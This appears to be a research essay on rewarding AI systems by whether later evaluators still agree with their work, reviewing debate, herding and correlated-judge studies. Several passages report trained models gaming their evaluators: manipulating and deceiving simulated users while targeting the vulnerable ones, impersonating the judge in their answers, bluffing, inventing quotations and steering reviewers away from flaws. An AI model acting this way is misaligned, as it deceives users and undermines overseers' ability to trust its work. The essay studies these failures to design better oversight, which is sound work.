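In the position paper *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*, Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026) argue that the order and structure of communication determine how a group of AI agents behaves, and that larger models make matters worse. In their supporting experiment, four copies of a model played a regulator, a data scientist, a risk manager and a consumer advocate. The copies decided in turn on 5,760 invented loan applications, and each saw the earlier decisions and the reasons for them.

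Bajaj and colleagues report that copies of a model with 3 billion parameters agreed about 90% of the time and corrected 20% of errors. Copies of models with at least 70 billion parameters agreed more than 99.9% of the time and corrected almost none. They interpret this as a cascade in which later copies repeat the first decision.

Those figures can't establish a cascade, because four copies of a capable model might agree on most loans without seeing one another's decisions. The researchers also ran a version without communication, but the paper does not report how often the roles agreed when each judged alone. It also includes no table to support the figures.

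The results for different orders are better evidence. The researchers tried all 24 orders of the four roles. With the 70-billion-parameter model, the approval rate ranged from 71.5% to 93.2%, so changing the order could change the decision on at least a fifth of applications. If the roles had agreed on 99.9% of applications without influencing one another, the order would hardly have mattered.

In the paper's own data, order mattered less for the larger model, although the text describes the effect as growing with scale. The smaller model's approvals ranged from 36.4% to 95.4% depending on order, a spread of 59 percentage points, compared with 21.7 for the larger model. Hashemi and colleagues likewise found less herding in more capable models. The claim that structure matters is much better supported than the claim that scale makes the effect worse.

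### First impressions that harden

An evaluator that sees nobody else's verdict still has its own first impression. The Martingale Scores that He and colleagues measured were mostly positive, meaning that models' beliefs tended to move further in the direction they already leaned. The score is the slope M of a straight line fitted to many questions at once:

change in belief = M × starting belief + constant

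He and colleagues measured the score for each step of reasoning, so the effect can compound. If M is 0.1 at every step, two evaluators that start 0.20 apart will be about 0.32 apart after five steps, even though neither has received new evidence.

A positive score can reflect justified confidence rather than stubbornness. A model may word its first impression too cautiously, then become more confident as it works through the problem, which would make it more accurate. On the fitted trend for the forecasting questions, however, models with a score of zero did slightly better than someone who always answers 50%, while models with a score of 0.04 did worse. This suggests that their extra confidence was mostly unjustified, although a correlation cannot prove that entrenchment caused the errors.

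He et al. also had models predict whether a machine-learning conference would accept a paper, using its abstract and reviews. This task is closer to a later evaluator's job, since the model reads other people's assessments before giving its own. The average score for models reasoning alone was 0.086, but the study did not show a link between scores and accuracy. The researchers suspect that acceptance decisions are too noisy to serve as correct answers.

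Simple remedies had little effect. Across the experiments, the average score was 0.072 with an instruction to think critically and 0.075 with no instruction. Debate between two copies of a model looked promising on forecasting questions, where none of its scores differed significantly from zero, but 11 of its 18 scores on the conference papers were significantly positive.

### The same mistakes

Hiding earlier verdicts prevents herding, but AI evaluators that never communicate can still make the same mistakes. The nine judges in Kohli's study worked separately but provided only about two votes' worth of evidence. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, tested 32 models on questions from the same three collections and found between 1.97 and 2.23 effective votes by the same measure.

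In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 AI judges checked product labels for online shopping. The average correlation between their errors was 0.36, so their 21 votes were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes (21 / (1 + 20 × 0.36)).

Asking one model repeatedly adds even less evidence. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings from the same model carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. A developer who reruns the same evaluator every month would get a long record of agreement that contains little more evidence than the first verdict.

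For the password change, take two AI evaluators that are each right 70% of the time, with a correlation of 0.36 between their errors. The chance that both approve a flawed change is

0.3 × 0.3 + 0.36 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.166

If the two evaluators' errors were independent, the chance that both approve an unsound change would be 0.09. Correlated errors raise that chance, and they also raise the chance that both approve a sound change, from 0.49 to 0.566. Two approvals therefore multiply the odds that the change is sound by 3.4 instead of 5.4. The first approval multiplies the odds by 2.3, and the second by only 1.5.

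#### The same wrong answer

Models often get the same questions wrong and give the same wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models both got a question wrong on one large collection of tests, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. The rate was higher for more accurate models, and slightly higher for models from the same company. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that answered its legal questions wrongly picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

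The legal questions also show that a majority vote can reject a correct answer. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. A reward based on the share of evaluators who agree would therefore often have gone to the wrong answer. Kohli tried giving more weight to better judges, and to judges whose errors followed a known pattern. Even with access to the correct answers, these methods recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors.

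Repeating the question may not expose mistakes that models share. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared four OpenAI and Anthropic models on 46 hard science questions, and all four failed on six of them. When models from both companies chose the same wrong option, both tended to do so with high confidence. The study was small and exploratory, and some of the questions may have been faulty.

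#### Choosing different models

Using models from different developers helps less than one might expect. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) had pairs of models, drawn from 15 open models of up to 405 billion parameters, judge the same claims independently. They read the judgements from both the models' answers and their internal activity. With one method of reading internal activity, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that share rose slightly.

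In the password change example, using slightly more accurate evaluators can help more than using unrelated ones. Lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the chance that both evaluators approve a flawed change from 16.6% to 14.5%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but making each evaluator right 75% of the time reduces that chance to 13.0%.

Variety among judges still has some value. The *SynthAVE* panel did better than any of its members, whose errors correlated at 0.53 within model families and 0.34 between them. Li and colleagues found that replacing one or two strong judges with weaker but less similar ones could improve a small panel's accuracy, but by at most about one percentage point.

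Gorbett and colleagues also looked for shared errors that a developer could detect without knowing the answers. They gave models pairs of contradictory claims, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one, so two models that accept the same pair share an error.

When the researchers adjusted for models' general tendency to say yes, up to 37% of the claims that two models jointly accepted were false, and a check for contradictions could prove that at least 11% were. The check missed the rest because models that accept a false claim and reject its true counterpart don't contradict themselves. It therefore finds fewer of an evaluator's mistakes when the evaluator is more consistent.

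These models judged fixed claims that someone else had written. Gorbett and colleagues note that errors may be more strongly correlated when one model judges another's output. If an AI system overlooks the empty-password case while writing the code, its evaluators may overlook it for the same reason.

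## What training on this reward would teach a model

A durability reward can rise either because more of the model's claims are true or because later evaluators discover fewer of its false ones.

The survival formula shows how these compare. Let p be the share of a model's code changes that are sound, a the chance that a later engineer approves a sound change, and c the chance that an engineer catches the flaw in an unsound one. If three engineers judge each change independently, the average reward is

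p × a³ + (1 − p) × (1 − c)³

With 80% of changes sound, and engineers who approve 90% of sound changes and catch 40% of flaws, this comes to 0.63. Changing one thing at a time gives these results:

| What changes | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.63 |
| The model makes half as many flawed changes | 0.68 |
| The model proposes only changes too trivial to contain a flaw | 0.73 |
| Each engineer is half as likely to catch a flaw | 0.69 |
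| Engineers examine the code half as often, and otherwise confirm the old verdict | 0.79 |
| Engineers dismiss half of the problems they notice, whether real or not | 0.79 |

The developer wants the model to make fewer flawed changes, but here that adds less to the reward than anything else in the table. If better engineers caught 90% of flaws, the ranking would change. Halving the number of flaws would then add 0.07 to the average reward, and halving the catch rate would add only 0.03.

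Training can produce this behavior even if the model never plans a deception. If some of its arguments happen to steer engineers away from a weak spot, those arguments get more reward, and training makes them more common.

### Which reward choices strengthen which incentive

The reward encourages claims that are true and easy to check. For example, an engineer reviewing a change is less likely to raise a mistaken objection if they can run a test. If the rate of mistaken objections fell from 10% to 1%, a sound change would survive three checks 97% of the time instead of 73%, so a model with sound work gains by making it easy to test. This incentive is strongest when later evaluators have their own evidence and better tools than the first evaluator.

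Safe claims also score well. The survival and share formulas give as much reward for renaming a variable as for repairing a login system. Even when the developer sets the task, the model can make a modest claim, such as that the change passes the existing tests, instead of the more useful claim that it is secure. The closeness formula favours questions on which the last evaluator's opinion is easy to predict. The improvement score, however, discourages safe claims.

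Rules that count silence as agreement most reward claims that are hard to test. The closeness formula also rewards them, since an evaluator who cannot test a claim tends to keep the opinion the argument gave them.

If silence counts as agreement, a model also gains by discouraging later evaluators from re-examining its arguments. Even when the developer requires a fixed number of verdicts, the model can gain by leading evaluators to check its arguments only superficially.

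Finally, the model can increase its reward by influencing what later evaluators believe. It has the most opportunity when they read its argument, ask it questions or let it answer objections. It can do so without making false statements, since a selection of true ones can also mislead, as in the conspiracy experiments. The improvement score doesn't prevent this, because it treats the final estimate as correct even if the model's argument helped produce it.

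### Evaluators whom the system can change

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) formalizes this last incentive. In standard reinforcement learning theory, a fixed function assigns a reward to each action. In the paper's version, the reward also depends on the evaluator's cognitive state, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions, and the AI system's actions can change that state.

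Their main example is Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories. Bob would initially give this a reward of −100. But seeing the material turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who gives it +100. The best course for the system depends on which Bob does the scoring:

- If Bob scores each step as it happens, the first conspiracy theory costs 100 and each later one earns 100. Influencing him pays from the third step onwards.
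- If Bob scores everything at the end, even the first step earns +100, because the man who would have objected no longer exists. Influencing him pays immediately.
- If the system uses Bob's initial scores throughout, it leaves him alone. But if he was already a conspiracy theorist, it keeps him one, and pulls him back if he starts to change his mind.

Carroll and colleagues call the second option final reward. Using it is sensible in one respect, since people often judge better in retrospect, but the researchers conclude that it gives an AI system "carte blanche" to influence people. They classify ordinary RLHF as similar because evaluators score an answer after reading it.

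The closeness formula is also a final reward, since only the last evaluator's opinion counts. The survival formula is stricter because it requires everyone along the way to agree. But it uses only the opinions that engineers actually came to hold, and the system may have shaped all of them.

Carroll and colleagues propose a stronger test, unambiguous desirability. A system passes if the person would judge its behaviour to be at least as good as doing nothing in every state they could have reached, including states that never occurred. In Bob's case, only doing nothing passes. They compare eight ways of choosing whose judgement counts, and find that each either rewards some undesirable influence or can be too cautious to be practical.

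Bob's example concerns preferences, so it may be unclear which version of him is right. Whether the password change contains a flaw is a question of fact. But the engineers' beliefs still determine the reward, so the incentive to change them is the same.

#### How far ahead the system looks

Delaying the verdict sometimes removes the incentive to manipulate. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which gets a click today but makes users trust the website less. A system trained only on the next click is rewarded for clickbait, while one trained on a longer period learns to avoid it. A delay helps in the same way with a flaw that soon locks customers out of their accounts.

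A longer period can also strengthen the incentive to manipulate. Some kinds of manipulation take too many steps to be tried in short training interactions, and others reduce reward at first and need a longer period to make up the loss. Carroll and colleagues prove that, in a simple class of cases, influencing a person becomes the best strategy over a long enough period if the changed person gives higher rewards on average than the unchanged person ever would.

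The developer can choose how long to wait separately from how long the system can act. A system that submits one argument and then has no further contact with the engineers has far fewer ways to influence them during the six months than one that answers their questions throughout.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models on approval from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. When only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify those users and behaved appropriately with everyone else.

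This makes the problem hard to find by sampling. An auditor who reads 100 randomly chosen conversations has a 13% chance of seeing no vulnerable user. A model trained on a durability reward could similarly learn to take more care when its code will go to a demanding reviewer, and the average reviewer's experience would look better than the worst case. The users were simulated, though, and the researchers chose how vulnerable to make them, so the experiment shows that training can produce this strategy but not how often it would with real people.

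### The dispute over learning to mislead

The study by Wen and colleagues was for some time the leading evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, a 2026 critique in ICLR Blogposts, argues that faults in the training set-up may explain much of the effect. Micah Carroll, who led the theoretical work on influence, was one of the critics' advisers, so the dispute is over this evidence and not over whether the risk exists.

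The critics found in the code that the reading task cut each story off at about 480 tokens. In 86% to 88% of cases, the remaining text lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward model, which scored the answers during training, was given only the question, the two possible answers and the argument, without any of the story. Since the model in training usually could not work out the right answer and the reward model could not recognise it, there was little to reward besides a plausible argument.

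The critics first reran the experiment with the original settings and got a similar result. They then used a newer model, asked it to reason step by step, and gave both it and the reward model the full stories. The reward rose again, but this time accuracy also rose, from 49% to 72%. When they used the newer model with the shortened stories, accuracy stayed close to chance and did not fall. The missing text therefore explains why the model learned so little, but the other changes must account for part of the difference.

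Wen told the critics that the reward model had no access to the story because human judges in earlier debate experiments had none either. The critics reply that those judges had other sources of information and that the original paper never mentions the restriction.

The critique covers only part of the study. The critics reran one of the two reward schemes for the reading task and did not repeat the experiments with human evaluators. They found a milder version of the problem in the programming task, where the code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions, but did not retrain those models. They also accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has happened in real products trained on user feedback. The effect sizes in the original study are now poor evidence about normal RLHF.

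The rerun shows how much depends on what the evaluator can see. When neither the model nor the reward model had the story, training produced arguments but didn't make them accurate, whereas when both had it, the model learned to read the story. Engineers who are asked later whether an attacker got in last March, after the server logs have been deleted, are in the same position as the reward model without the story. A durability reward based on the judgments of a hundred such engineers could still give the model no incentive to be accurate.

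### Waiting for an outcome

RLHS, a method from Liang and colleagues, gives the evaluator information that was not available during the conversation. That information makes learning an outcome different from getting a second opinion.

A customer who needs an 8K television rates the chatbot at the end of the conversation. They think there is a 90% chance the recommended set has 8K resolution. If a suitable set is worth 1 to them and an unsuitable one −1, they expect a value of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The chatbot can raise this expectation, and with it the rating, just by sounding more certain. A second customer who reads the same conversation will probably expect about 0.8 too.

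In RLHS, a separate model simulates the purchase and reveals whether the television has the feature. If it doesn't, the value is −1 however convincing the chatbot was. Liang and colleagues stress that the simulation does not have to be perfect. The chatbot cannot improve the simulated outcome by talking up the product, as long as the simulation does not depend on what the chatbot told the customer. It could still learn to recommend products whose outcomes the simulation overestimates.

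The researchers trained Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B on 10,000 comparisons for each task, with Llama-3.1-70B playing both the customer and the world. The tasks were shopping, choosing a restaurant and choosing a course. For the study with people, 200 participants used one of two versions of the shopping chatbot:

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
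| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returned products | 64% | 23% |

Participants liked the two chatbots about equally until they learned what they had bought, so a reward based on a second reading of the conversation might not have captured any difference between them. For the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, those ratings did not correlate significantly with the real value of the decision. They did for the other chatbot, so its training also made first impressions more informative.

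The benefits extended somewhat beyond shopping. The original Llama-3-8B scored 0.44 on a standard set of tests for invented facts. It scored 0.43 after training on immediate ratings and 0.50 after training on hindsight ratings.

The outcome was also incomplete. In the human study, people who bought nothing received no further information, so a customer whom the chatbot had talked out of a good purchase never learned that it was good. Code that nobody attacks has the same problem. If six months pass without a break-in, the password check may be sound, or it may be that no attacker tried an empty password.

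For the password change, the equivalent of RLHS would be simulating attacks and showing the engineers the results. This works only if the simulation includes the attack that matters. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture long and complicated chains of cause and effect, and those are the cases where a developer would most want to wait.

### Training against a critic

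If no outcome is available, a developer can reward someone for finding errors. Later engineers may have little reason to look for them, but the critic in a debate gets more reward whenever the judge rejects the other side's answer. The experiments by Kenton and colleagues show what happens when training includes this incentive.

One model, of the same class as Gemini 2.5 Flash, learned two roles. As Alice, it solved competition mathematics problems, and as Bob, it argued that Alice's solution was wrong. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not change during training. In some runs, Alice could also reply to Bob.

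| | Alice alone | With a critic | With a critic and a rebuttal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Peaked at 72.6%, then fell | Peaked at 74.7% and held | No better than a critic alone, except with a weakened judge |
| Judge's ability to tell right from wrong | Declined steadily | Stayed stable much longer | Best of the three with a weakened judge |
| Persuasion tactics | Alice impersonated the judge | Bob quibbled, and bluffed when the judge was weak | Both sides used emphatic language |

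Training directly on the correct answers gave a peak accuracy of 77.3%, and the critic closed 45% of the gap between training Alice alone and that peak. The larger benefit was that accuracy held up as training continued, because a developer without an answer key cannot tell when accuracy has peaked and so does not know when to stop.

When Alice trained alone, it learned to insert comments written as if they came from the judge or from Bob. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. An AI system trained on a durability reward could learn something similar if its text can pass for an earlier reviewer's verdict.

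This impersonation did not appear with a critic. Bob learned to point out steps that Alice had skipped, but also to quibble about the wording of the question, such as whether a number had to be real. Kenton and colleagues had instructed Bob to confirm correct solutions. Bob often did so early in training, but it was rewarded only for rejection, and by the end it rarely conceded.

#### When a reply helps

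To see when further argument is useful, the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. Adding a critic now helped, and adding a rebuttal helped more. The rebuttal made Alice nearly as accurate as it had been with the normal judge and no rebuttal.

The arguments got worse. Bob invented quotations and falsely accused Alice of misreading the question, and Alice answered with capital letters and accusations. The verdicts still improved, apparently because the exchange drew the judge's attention back to the mathematics. This is encouraging for training Alice, since the developer keeps only Alice's first answer. It is less encouraging for a durability reward, because later evaluators may read the whole exchange and repeat its false statements in their own reviews.

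The critic also needed a word limit. Without one, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques, which the judge preferred, and soon won almost every debate. Kenton and colleagues report in their companion post that accuracy then collapsed. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, though they may also have kept Bob from explaining subtle errors. According to the paper, a concurrent study by Wells and colleagues also found that accuracy rose while the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections. Rewarding later evaluators for overturning a verdict would carry the same risk, because a well-presented false alarm could take the reward away from sound code.

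In another test, the researchers used the correct answers to train Bob alone. Bob learned to recognise which solutions were right, but made slow progress when the reward depended on convincing the judge of the truth. A model can therefore identify a true claim and still have trouble earning a reward that depends on someone else's agreement.

#### When the judge uses the critic

Elasky and colleagues examined when a critic improves a judge's verdicts on programming and visual logic puzzles. They measured the quality of the verdicts but did not train a model on them. Debate did better than open consultancy in three of five pairings of a stronger debater with a weaker judge, by 14 to 16 percentage points on a score that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect answers. One of these gains fell to 7 points under a simpler prompt. In the other two pairings, debate made no significant difference.

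In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. Neither was true in the other two. One of the unsuccessful judges, gpt-oss-20B, started to rely on the critic's work. Among the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed, it had done its own checking in 67% to 82% without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one.

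The two conditions held or failed together in all five pairings, so it is unclear which mattered more. But a developer can easily measure both on problems with known answers before using a critic.

Rebuttals added almost nothing. In the successful pairings, verdicts with and without them agreed 94% to 99% of the time, which fits Kenton and colleagues' result for their normal judge. Once a capable judge has seen and checked a good objection, further argument rarely changes the verdict.

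### Flaws that nobody can find

A critic can only point out a flaw it can find. The counting game in which Alice gives a false number of primes works because Bob can tell which half of the range has the wrong count. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020) describes the case where Bob can't tell.

Researchers ran debates between people, on physics problems and other subjects, and found that a dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. In this situation, called the obfuscated arguments problem, both debaters knew the conclusion was false, but neither knew which step was wrong.

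Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that it is not prime. The dishonest debater claims that it is, because it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. At least one of these statements must be false, but finding out which would help to factor the number, which is extremely hard, so the honest debater can reply only that there is a mistake somewhere.

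Barnes and Christiano do not think this example would fool a careful judge, who could learn that testing for primes is much easier than factoring. They were more worried about the physics debates, where honest arguments were also long and depended on many steps. In both cases, the judge saw a complicated argument, one debater who thought it was probably free of errors, and another who thought it probably contained an error.

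Such an argument usually survives spot checks. If one step in a thousand is false, and three later engineers each check twenty steps at random, the argument survives 94% of the time. A flawless argument would always survive, so survival multiplies the odds that an argument is sound by only 1.06. The durability reward is almost the same for both arguments, and the flawed one may be much easier to write.

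Barnes and Christiano concluded that an argument should be trusted only if it is short enough for someone to find a single flaw in it, or robust enough to remain correct unless it has many flaws. They doubted that arguments of either kind could justify many important decisions.

#### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, respond by changing the second debater's job. In earlier forms of debate, Bob had to find the false step. Here Bob is an estimator, who only has to say how likely each step is to be true:

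1. Alice, the prover, answers the question. Bob estimates the probability of each answer, and Alice earns a small reward that depends on how likely Bob thinks Alice's answer is.
2. Alice breaks the claim into a few smaller claims, and Bob estimates how likely they are to be true, separately and in combination.
3. Alice says whether Bob's earlier estimate for the whole claim was too high or too low. If Alice has the direction right, it earns the gap between that estimate and what Bob's new estimates imply. If Alice has it wrong, it loses that amount.
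4. Alice picks one of the smaller claims, and they repeat the process. At the last step, a person judges a claim small enough to check, and this verdict replaces Bob's new estimates.

Suppose an argument has ten parts, one of them false, and neither debater knows which. If Bob had to pick the false part, he would miss it nine times out of ten. If he instead estimates how likely each part is to be true, he can give each one 90% and still reject the whole argument, because he knows that one part is false. Whichever part Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only 0.1. If Alice hides the flaw again at the next level, the error shrinks to 0.01, so she earns almost nothing by hiding it.

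An AI system earns a survival reward when nobody can find a flaw in its argument, even if there is one, whereas in prover-estimator debate it has to show that doubts about its argument are unreasonable.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two guarantees. An honest prover with a suitable argument can earn at least a certain average reward against any estimator. For any dishonest prover, some estimator using a comparable amount of computation keeps the prover's average reward close to that amount times the share of its answers that are correct. A developer could therefore tell from the average reward whether training had worked.

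A suitable argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about its parts cause only small doubts about its conclusion. If each part has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of being wrong, where ρ measures how fragile the argument is. In one example, two-thirds of the studies on a drug find that it works. A quarter of those positive studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so ρ is 4. In a chain of a hundred steps that must all be correct, a 1% chance of error in each could add up to a 100% chance that the conclusion is wrong, so ρ is 100.

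Unstable arguments earn a low reward, even when they are true. This makes the method safe but limits its use. Security is a difficult case because a single hole can make a system insecure even if a hundred other checks are correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that a programmer could support a claim about code with many overlapping tests, so that the conclusion doesn't depend on any one of them.

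The guarantee also requires much more computation for deep or fragile arguments. The honest prover's minimum reward is 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels. With ρ = 4 and three levels, that is 1/256. The estimator's error must be less than a tenth of this to distinguish a prover who is always right from one who is right 90% of the time. The theorem's bound on the estimator's computation grows with the inverse square of that error, which here is a factor of about 6.6 million. This is a worst-case bound, and a practical system might need far less computation.

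An earlier version of the proof defined stability incorrectly, which left an error in the main theorem. Three researchers found and fixed the error, and they are now co-authors of the paper.

Guan and Hou (2026) made the first attempt to train models this way in *When Debate Fails*. They used Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on reading-comprehension questions. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and in a sample debate it gave probabilities near 50% at every level. The prover hardly changed during training and often broke claims into parts that had little to do with the original claim.

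Guan and Hou blame the result on a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what models can learn in training, and do not think it refutes the theory. They also argue that scale alone does not explain the failure. But their models were too weak to play the game properly even when nobody was hiding a flaw, so the experiment does not show how capable models would behave. It does show that a model may fail to learn the behaviour that would earn the most reward, whether the incentive is good or bad.

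### Debates that keep changing direction

Even if debaters can find every relevant fact, the verdict may depend on when the debate stops. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, study this with a simple model in which the world consists of many separate facts. The debaters take turns revealing one fact each, and they can't lie because the judge could check. The judge updates correctly on each fact but ignores the debaters' reasons for choosing it.

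If the answer depends on no more facts than one debater has turns, the truth wins, since an honest debater can reveal all of them. With just one more relevant fact, the result can be as wrong as possible. Kovařík and Carey describe three ways in which this happens:

- Some questions are unfair to one side. To prove that a password check has no holes, a debater has to cover every case, while the opponent need only avoid helping.
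- Some evidence is distracting. One debater raises an unlikely problem, and the other has to spend a turn, or several, showing that an equally unlikely fix takes care of it.
- Some debates are unstable, and each new fact can reverse the verdict.

In an unstable debate, the judge can be confident and wrong again and again. Suppose the judge learns that the code accepts empty passwords, then that the server rejects them first, then that an old mobile app bypasses the server, with each fact reversing the verdict. If ten facts remain and the judge thinks each has a 1% chance of being another reversal, the judge is 91% sure of the current verdict. After another reversal, the judge is 92% sure of the opposite verdict. Kovařík and Carey point out that whoever spoke last may always appear to have won.

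A confident verdict that hasn't changed for a while is therefore weak evidence that such a question is settled. If the debaters have run out of time, or nobody has looked for the next fact, the current verdict will still stand on the reward date and earn the full durability reward. A procedure that waits for the estimate to stop changing, such as market making, could end between two reversals.

A developer can get a better warning of error by running the same debate twice, with a different side speaking last each time. In Kovařík and Carey's model, if the order changes the judge's final probability by 0.6 under optimal play, the worst-case error is at least 0.3. A small change doesn't show that the error is small, because a debate can reach the same wrong answer in either order.

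Early verdicts are much easier to trust on questions that people settle by weighing independent pros and cons. Each argument then moves the log odds by a fixed amount, and if each side presents its strongest arguments first, its later ones can't be stronger. Suppose one side leads by 3 and the other side's latest argument was worth 0.5. Four more arguments can recover at most 2, so the judge can stop before hearing them and know that the verdict would have lasted.

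## Ways to keep later agreement informative

The simplest way to stop later engineers from copying earlier ones is to hide the earlier verdicts. Other remedies change what evaluators report, or pay them to find errors.

### Blind re-evaluation

If each engineer is right 70% of the time, a chain in which everyone sees the earlier verdicts settles on the right answer 84.5% of the time, however long it runs. The majority of five engineers who can't see each other's verdicts does about as well, at 83.7%. With nine such engineers the majority is right 90% of the time, and with fifteen, 95%. The developer should reward the majority verdict or the share of approvals instead of survival, which requires every engineer to approve, because all nine would approve a sound change only 4% of the time.

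Da and Huang (2015), in *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, studied blind judgement on Estimize, a website where financial analysts, students and others forecast company earnings. Da and Huang could see from the site's records whether a forecaster had looked at other people's forecasts first. Across 1,317 earnings announcements, people who looked made better forecasts, but the average of everyone's forecasts got worse.

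Seeing earlier forecasts can make a person's own forecast more accurate but the group's average less accurate. For example, if three equally well-informed people forecast in turn, the second and third might give half the weight to their own information and half to the average forecast so far. The third person's average squared error is then 59% lower than if they had forecast alone, because their forecast draws on all three people's information. But the first person's information makes up 62.5% of the final average instead of a third, and the average squared error of the group's forecast is 39% larger than if all three had forecast separately.

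People might choose to look at others' forecasts only when they know little, so Da and Huang also ran experiments with Estimize. In a pilot, they hid the other forecasts from randomly chosen users for 13 randomly chosen stocks, then revealed them and let the users revise. The average blind forecast was more accurate than the average revised forecast for 10 stocks, less accurate for two, and equally accurate for one. Estimize switched to blind forecasting in November 2015. The sample is small, and these forecasters soon learned the true earnings, while reviewers of an argument may never learn whether it was correct.

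Blind evaluation takes more time because evaluators can't rely on each other's work. Shen (2025), in *Sequential Solicitation of Costly Information*, finds that this can be worthwhile. In that model, someone pays advisers to gather information and make a recommendation, and does best by approaching them one at a time without revealing what earlier advisers said.

An engineer who judges blind also can't learn that a colleague has already found the empty-password flaw. The Estimize pilot suggests a compromise in which the engineer gives a blind verdict first, then sees the history and can revise the verdict. The developer can base the reward on the blind verdict and use the revised one to decide what to do with the code.

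Hiding verdicts does nothing about mistakes that evaluators share, like those of the nine AI judges in Kohli's study.

### Hiding the argument as well

Blind engineers who all read the same misleading argument may all make the same mistake. Suppose it is so effective that each engineer is right only 40% of the time. Adding engineers then makes the majority less accurate:

| Blind evaluators | Majority right if each is right 70% of the time | Majority right if each is right 40% of the time |
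|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 40% |
| 5 | 84% | 32% |
| 9 | 90% | 27% |
| 15 | 95% | 21% |

The strict form of blind re-evaluation avoids this by hiding the argument too.

Hiding an argument from later evaluators also withholds any evidence it contains. Suppose an honest argument would raise each engineer's accuracy from 70% to 80%. A majority of nine would then be right 98% of the time with honest arguments, 27% with misleading ones and 90% with none. The majority would therefore be right more often without the arguments if more than 11% of them were misleading. Training on a durability reward could increase that share, so showing the arguments may be the better choice at the start of training but not by the end.

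Evaluators cannot check some claims without reading the argument for them. Checking a long proof, for example, requires reading it, whereas an engineer can test a password check without reading anything about it.

A developer can also show the argument to only half of the evaluators and compare the two groups' approval rates. In the example, 60% of engineers who read the misleading argument would approve the flawed change, compared with 30% of those who did not. Such a gap doesn't prove that the argument is misleading, since a good argument also raises approval, but the developer can use it to find claims whose acceptance depends on the argument and check them more closely.

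### Early evaluators who judge separately

Some engineers need to see the record, for example because they are about to build on the code. A developer can show it to them and hide it from only the first few evaluators. Banerjee proposed this remedy for herding, and Sgroi (2002), in *Optimizing Information in the Herd*, analysed it for a planner who can force some people to decide early.

If nine engineers judge the password change separately and everyone after them sees all the verdicts, the chain settles on the right answer 93.7% of the time, up from 84.5%. The later engineers copy a better-informed majority, but they still end up copying, so the hundredth approval again adds no information.

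*Multi-Issue Social Learning* (2016) calculates that the best number of separate early evaluators is 10 in a group of 30, 16 in a group of 50 and 30 in a group of 100. The number is limited because early evaluators in these models act on their guesses and suffer from their mistakes. An engineer who fills in a review form loses nothing by being wrong, so a developer can keep a larger share of evaluators blind.

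There are better designs than a single early group, and *Multi-Issue Social Learning* considers several layers of such evaluators. But layers would recreate the situation in which Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker's participants did so badly, where readers have to avoid double-counting evidence that several reports share.

Sellers can also use early adopters. Sgroi explains some promotions as firms' attempts to overcome herding and maximise sales, and the analysis includes firms whose product is worthless. The developer should therefore choose the early evaluators, without any influence from the AI system.

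### Reporting evidence instead of belief

If evaluators have to see one another's reports, they can at least give probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts, which prevents cascades as long as everyone reads the reports carefully.

Careless readers of earlier evaluations can do worse when those evaluations give probabilities than when they give verdicts. In *Rational and Naive Herding*, Eyster and Rabin find that people who treat every earlier report as independent can converge on a wrong answer and become fully confident in it, even when the reports are detailed enough for rational people to avoid the mistake.

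Suppose ten engineers make this mistake. Ann reports her own result. Ben adds his result to Ann's report, and Carol adds hers to both of theirs, so she counts Ann's result twice. Dan counts Ann's result four times, and the tenth engineer counts it 256 times, giving it as much weight as the other nine results combined. If Ann and Ben found the change sound and the other eight found a problem, the probability that it is sound, given all ten results, is 0.6%, but the tenth engineer would report almost exactly 100%.

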